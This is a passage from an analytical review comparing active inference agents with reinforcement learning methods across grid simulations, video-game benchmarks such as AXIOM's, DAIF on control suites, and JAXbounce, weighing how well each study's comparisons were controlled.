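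This is the best evidence among these simulations that the objective itself can help, since all the agents learned in the same way. But the researchers chose λ by looking at the results, and changed it from 0.1 for the stationary task to 0.5 for the switching one. They tried decreasing λ over time and letting the agent learn it, but neither removed the long-run problem. The result shows an advantage over two good general methods, but the comparison left out algorithms designed for switching bandits.

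### Two objectives with the same planner

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) reports a similarly controlled comparison on a task that needs planning. An agent lives on a 5×5 grid with food sources in two opposite corners. It loses one unit of energy per step, gains energy by eating, and dies when it runs out. Each source fills and empties at random, and the agent can only tell whether a source has food by going to it.

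One study compared an agent that minimises expected free energy (EFE) with one that follows the Maximum Occupancy Principle (MOP), which keeps its future behaviour as varied as possible. In the version tested, MOP amounts to maximum entropy RL with every reward set to zero. The MOP agent still looks for food, because a dead agent has no choices left. Both agents used the same world model, belief updates and discount factor, and both planned over belief states, so the comparison controls for nearly everything except the objective.

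At high precision, the EFE agent spent 99.8% of its time at one food source. It survived for 4,883 steps on average, compared with 539 at the lowest precision tested, where it roamed most of the grid. The MOP agent kept travelling between the two sources. At the precision where the two agents' lifespans were most similar, the MOP agent made 13.3 trips between sources per 1,000 steps and the EFE agent made 3.8.

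The EFE agent stayed near food both because it preferred not to starve and because its observations were reliable only at a food source. The ambiguity term in its score penalises unreliable observations, so in this environment the part of the EFE that should encourage exploration helped keep the agent in one place. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote expect such an agent to explore more widely where there is more to be uncertain about.

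Neither agent was trying to maximise an external reward, so the experiment cannot show which objective would work better on a task set by an engineer. Moreno-Bote also helped develop the MOP. The EFE agent's behaviour depended on how heavily the researchers penalised death. The preferences they had given it implied a penalty of about 1,382, but they used 100 because the agent became very cautious at the higher value and covered much less of the grid. When they set the penalty to zero, the agent preferred being nearly dead to being well fed, except at the higher precisions.

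## Benchmark results of active inference agents on larger tasks

In the small simulations, researchers could write down most of the agent's model by hand. Robots and video games have too many possible states for that, so the agent has to learn its model. The usual approach is deep active inference, which uses neural networks to represent the generative model, the beliefs or the policy.

*Deconstructing deep active inference*, by Champion, Grześ and colleagues, reviews the first agents of this kind, most of which appeared between 2018 and 2020. Zafeirios Fountas and colleagues built the most complete one in 2020. It used four neural networks and planned with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones. It solved dSprites, a task where the agent moves a shape across an image to the correct corner, but Champion and colleagues struggled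 to reproduce its results in a second environment. They also found that papers defined the EFE differently. One paper's formula for information gain required hidden states that its published code did not have.

### Exploring with a learned model

*Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* (Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) tested an agent on existing RL tasks. The agent trained an ensemble of neural networks to predict how each action would change the state. To choose an action, it drew 700 random plans of 30 steps, kept the best 70, drew new plans similar to those, and repeated this seven times. The ensemble came from earlier RL research, and the planner was a general optimisation method from the 1990s. The new part was the objective, the free energy of the expected future (FEEF) instead of the expected free energy (EFE).

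The agent could see the true state, so it could gain information only about its own model. It estimated this gain from how much the networks disagreed. When they predict different results for an action, some of them must be wrong, so trying it should teach the agent more than trying an action whose result they agree on. RL researchers had already used ensemble disagreement this way, as Tschantz and colleagues acknowledge. The other part of the objective compared the agent's predicted reward with a preferred distribution centred on the highest possible reward. With the paper's settings, this works out to half the squared difference between the predicted reward and the maximum.

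In two of the tasks, the agent got a reward only when it reached the goal. One was the mountain car, this time without a training landscape to guide the agent. After one episode of random driving to collect data, the agent reached the goal on its first attempt and kept doing so. A version that pursued only reward stayed in the region that random actions can reach. A version that sought out transitions its model was unsure about also did poorly on average over 25 episodes. In the other task, catching a ball in a cup, all three versions learned equally fast. Tschantz and colleagues suggest this was because random actions were enough to find the goal.

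The mountain car result is good evidence that information gain helps, because the three versions shared a model and a planner. The other comparisons are weaker. On two tasks with a simulated running robot, the agent did much better than soft actor-critic, a leading model-free RL algorithm, did after 100 episodes. But Tschantz and colleagues write that model-based RL learns from far less data than model-free RL, and they did not run the reward-only version on these tasks. In a maze with no reward, their agent covered more ground than one that moved at random, but this is a weak test because RL has many exploration methods. The paper presents these results as graphs of four or five runs each, without a table of scores.

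### An information term that stopped exploration

Champion and colleagues built two agents that differed only in their objective. One maximised reward and the other minimised the EFE. Both used neural networks to compress images into a hidden state, predict the next state and estimate the long-term value of each action. Both were trained on dSprites, where the agent can move a shape up, down, left or right. When the shape crosses the bottom edge, the agent gets a positive reward near the correct corner, a negative one near the wrong corner and zero in the middle. If the shape hasn't crossed after 50 moves, the agent gets −1.

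The reward maximiser scored 0.99 and outperformed three standard RL algorithms with default settings. The EFE agent scored −0.02 and moved the shape down almost every time.

The cause was the way the agent calculated information gain. Instead of subtracting the information gain, the agent used a common approximation that adds

KL(Q(s|π) || Q(s))

where Q(s|π) is the state it predicted and Q(s) is the state it inferred after seeing the next image. The exact formula pairs each observation with the states that could have produced it. The approximation averages over the states the agent predicted beforehand, whatever it then observes, and this reverses the sign.

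Reading the sensor that is right 80% of the time should lower the agent's score by 0.19, but under the approximation it raises the score by 0.22. An agent that minimises the approximate score avoids any observation that would change its beliefs. Champion and colleagues' agent did so by repeating one action until it could predict the result almost perfectly. The best action to repeat was "down", which earns zero on average because the shape crosses the bottom edge on the correct side as often as on the wrong side. Repeating any other action earns −1.

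When Champion and colleagues added even 1% of the information term to a reward maximiser's objective partway through training, the agent's total reward fell sharply. The EFE agent solved the task, scoring 0.94, once they multiplied the reward by 1,000 and enlarged the network that estimates value. It succeeded only because the reward term was then so large that the information term hardly mattered.

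These results do not show that seeking information is a bad idea, since Tschantz and colleagues calculated information gain differently and their agent explored well. But Champion and colleagues describe the faulty formula as typical of deep active inference and consider the right one an open question. An engineer who uses neural networks has to approximate the EFE, and a poor approximation can stop the agent from exploring.

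### Learning games in 10,000 steps

The best-known recent active inference agent is AXIOM, from the company VERSES (Heins, Van de Maele et al., 2025). It was designed to learn simple video games from very little experience, and it uses no neural networks. Its model has four parts. The first divides the pixels of each frame into objects with a position, colour and shape, and the second sorts the objects into types. The third keeps a library of simple motions, such as falling or bouncing, that all objects share. The fourth predicts which motion each object will follow next and what reward the agent will get, based on the agent's action, the object's type and the nearest other object.

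The model starts small and adds a component whenever the existing ones cannot explain what the agent sees. Every 500 frames it merges components where it can, which lets it generalise from individual events. For example, after several separate penalties it can learn that the agent loses a point whenever the ball hits the bottom of the screen.

Heins and colleagues created ten games with single-coloured objects for the test and gave each agent 10,000 steps per game. They compared AXIOM with BBF, a model-free RL agent that learns from unusually little data, and DreamerV3, an RL agent that learns a world model with neural networks. They also tested AXIOM without its information gain term. The table shows the average total reward over ten runs.

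| Game | AXIOM | AXIOM without information gain | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −71 | −90 | −114 |
| Bounce | 27 | 8 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −7 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −32 | −37 | −45 |
| Explode | 180 | 190 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits | 182 | 200 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | 207 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 216 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 | 181 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −43 | −96 | −55 |

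AXIOM beat both RL agents in six games, by a very large margin in Gold and Hunt, and tied with the better one in two. On these averages it came last in Cross and Drive, although Heins and colleagues describe it as equal or better in every game. AXIOM had at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. On one graphics processor, AXIOM and BBF each took about half an hour to train on a game, and DreamerV3 took two and a half hours.

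The EFE does not explain this success. Without information gain, AXIOM scored higher in eight of the ten games, although most of the differences were within the variation between runs. This version also beat both RL agents in every game except Bounce. It chooses the plan with the highest predicted reward under a learned model, which makes it a model-based RL agent. Even in the full version, the researchers set the weight on information gain to 0.1 instead of the default of 1.

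Heins and colleagues explain that information gain sometimes led the agent into situations that were informative but brought penalties. But in Bounce, it helped the agent find rewards sooner. The total reward over 10,000 steps includes every penalty the agent takes while exploring, so information gain might do better in a longer test or one that scored only final performance.

The assumptions about objects seem to matter much more. Without merging, the score fell from 190 to 45 in Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt. When the researchers specified how close two objects must be to affect each other, the agent's average score rose in nine games and fell by one point in the tenth. They did not test AXIOM without objects or give an RL agent the same object model, so we don't know exactly how much of the advantage comes from these assumptions. As in FrozenLake, though, only the active inference agent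 started with a model that suited the task.

Heins and colleagues acknowledge that they engineered these assumptions by hand. They hope future agents will learn them from data, and they expect this would extend the approach to games such as Atari and Minecraft.

### Active inference inside an RL algorithm

*Distributional Active Inference*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, reports the strongest benchmark results. It builds on distributional RL, in which an agent estimates the whole range of total rewards that could follow an action instead of only the average. The agent does this by predicting quantiles, such as the total it has a 10% or a 50% chance of falling below.

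The new algorithm, DAIF, also estimates how uncertain each of these predictions is, and during training it gives errors less weight where that uncertainty is high. This is derived from a form of active inference in which the agent groups similar situations into abstract states and plans over those. DAIF does this without a world model, because the distribution of total rewards already summarises what is likely to happen.

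The first test of DAIF used a grid where the agent saw two coordinates but only one combination of them affected the outcome. As the grid grew, DAIF kept finding the best state while a model-based and a distributional RL algorithm failed. In a version where the coordinates could not be reduced this way, the three algorithms performed about equally well on large problems. This supports the paper's explanation that DAIF's advantage comes from grouping situations together.

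The main experiments compared DAIF with other algorithms on 19 control tasks: seven with soft robots, seven from the DeepMind Control Suite (a standard set of simulated robots), and five from the same suite in which the agent saw only camera images. The other algorithms included DTD3, which is DAIF without the active inference component. The researchers ranked the algorithms in each repetition of each task, with 1 as the best. The table shows the average ranks of DTD3 and DAIF, first by performance over all of training and then by final performance.

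| Suite | DTD3, whole of training | DAIF, whole of training | DTD3, final | DAIF, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft robots | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Control Suite | 2.4 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Control Suite from images | 2.9 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 2.0 |

DAIF had the best average rank of all the algorithms in every suite, on both measures, but took about 12% more computing time than DTD3. It had a higher final average than DTD3 in 17 of the 19 tasks, though in several the gap was smaller than the variation between runs. The size of the gap varied a lot between tasks. On the hardest running task, with a simulated dog, DAIF reached a final score of 382 and DTD3 reached 260. On a simple walking task for soft robots, DTD3 was slightly ahead, with 8.9 against 8.8.

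DTD3 differs from DAIF in only one component, so this test is much better controlled than the comparison between AXIOM and its rivals. But that component is part of the learning algorithm, and DAIF's objective is still to maximise expected total reward. The researchers state that it has no explicit EFE and no separate terms for reward and information, and that its uncertainty estimates encourage exploration only indirectly. DAIF also explores by adding random noise to its actions, which worked better than a bonus for random behaviour.

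The experiments therefore show that ideas from active inference can lead to a better RL algorithm, but not that an engineer should replace reward with the EFE. An RL researcher could have justified the same uncertainty estimates with ordinary Bayesian statistics, although active inference led the team to them. In the team's view, earlier work mostly rediscovered known exploration bonuses and "has not delivered major practical gains in state-of-the-art RL".

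### Benchmarks designed for active inference

Some defenders of active inference argue that existing control benchmarks suit RL but do not directly test planning under uncertainty, exploration for information or inference from unreliable observations (Kaul, Klar and colleagues, 2026, *JAXbounce*). They cite the DeepMind Control Suite, where DAIF did well, as an example. Their criticism is reasonable, since an agent that can see the whole state and gets frequent rewards has little need to seek information.

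Their alternative is a game like Pong, in which the agent moves a bat to meet a falling ball. The ball can fall straight down at a known speed, straight down at an unknown speed, or at an angle, and the researchers can add noise to what the agent sees. They compared an active inference agent with a simple controller that calculates where the ball will land and moves the bat there. Both tracked the ball with the same method. They report that under heavy noise the controller missed more often in the harder versions, while the active inference agent coped better if it could consider enough plans and look far enough ahead.

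The benchmark did not include an RL agent, so it has not yet tested the claim about RL. The main experiments also left out information gain because the agent already knew how the game worked. This reduces the expected free energy to the preference for hitting the ball, and an RL planner that used the log of that preference as its reward would choose the same plans. The result shows that looking ahead can beat a simple rule, though it took about 4.5 million passes through the model per trial.

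In a separate demonstration that did include information gain, Kaul and colleagues added friction that slowed the bat, and the agent's estimate of the friction rose from 0.25 towards the true value of 0.35. But any movement of the bat reveals something about friction, and they did not show a run without the information gain term for comparison.

De Vries makes a broader engineering case. A conventional robot may combine a vision network, a planner, a feedback controller and an RL algorithm, each with its own software, and he would replace them all with one kind of calculation. His example is robot football, where he writes that present-day robots would probably lose to a team of toddlers. The robots must decide within a fraction of a second whether to pass or shoot.

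That gap shows that robotics needs better methods, but it does not favour active inference over improved RL. His paper presents no benchmark comparisons, so his predictions about deadlines and failed sensors are untested against RL. A direct test would switch off a sensor or cut the computing budget mid-task, and compare the active inference agent with an RL agent trained with the same disruptions.

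The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests exploration, which advocates claim as a strength of active inference. It puts an agent in unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions, so the agent has to explore to discover the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the benchmark in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve all the environments and the leading AI models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

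AXIOM came out before this benchmark, and the papers on DAIF and JAXbounce report no score on it. It is unclear from GPT-6.2 Astra's scores how the model learned to explore, and the 30-point difference between the two setups shows that a result can depend heavily on the software around a model. Active inference researchers can still use these scores as a target on a task that should suit their approach. An agent as small as AXIOM could be useful even with a lower score if it cost much less to run.
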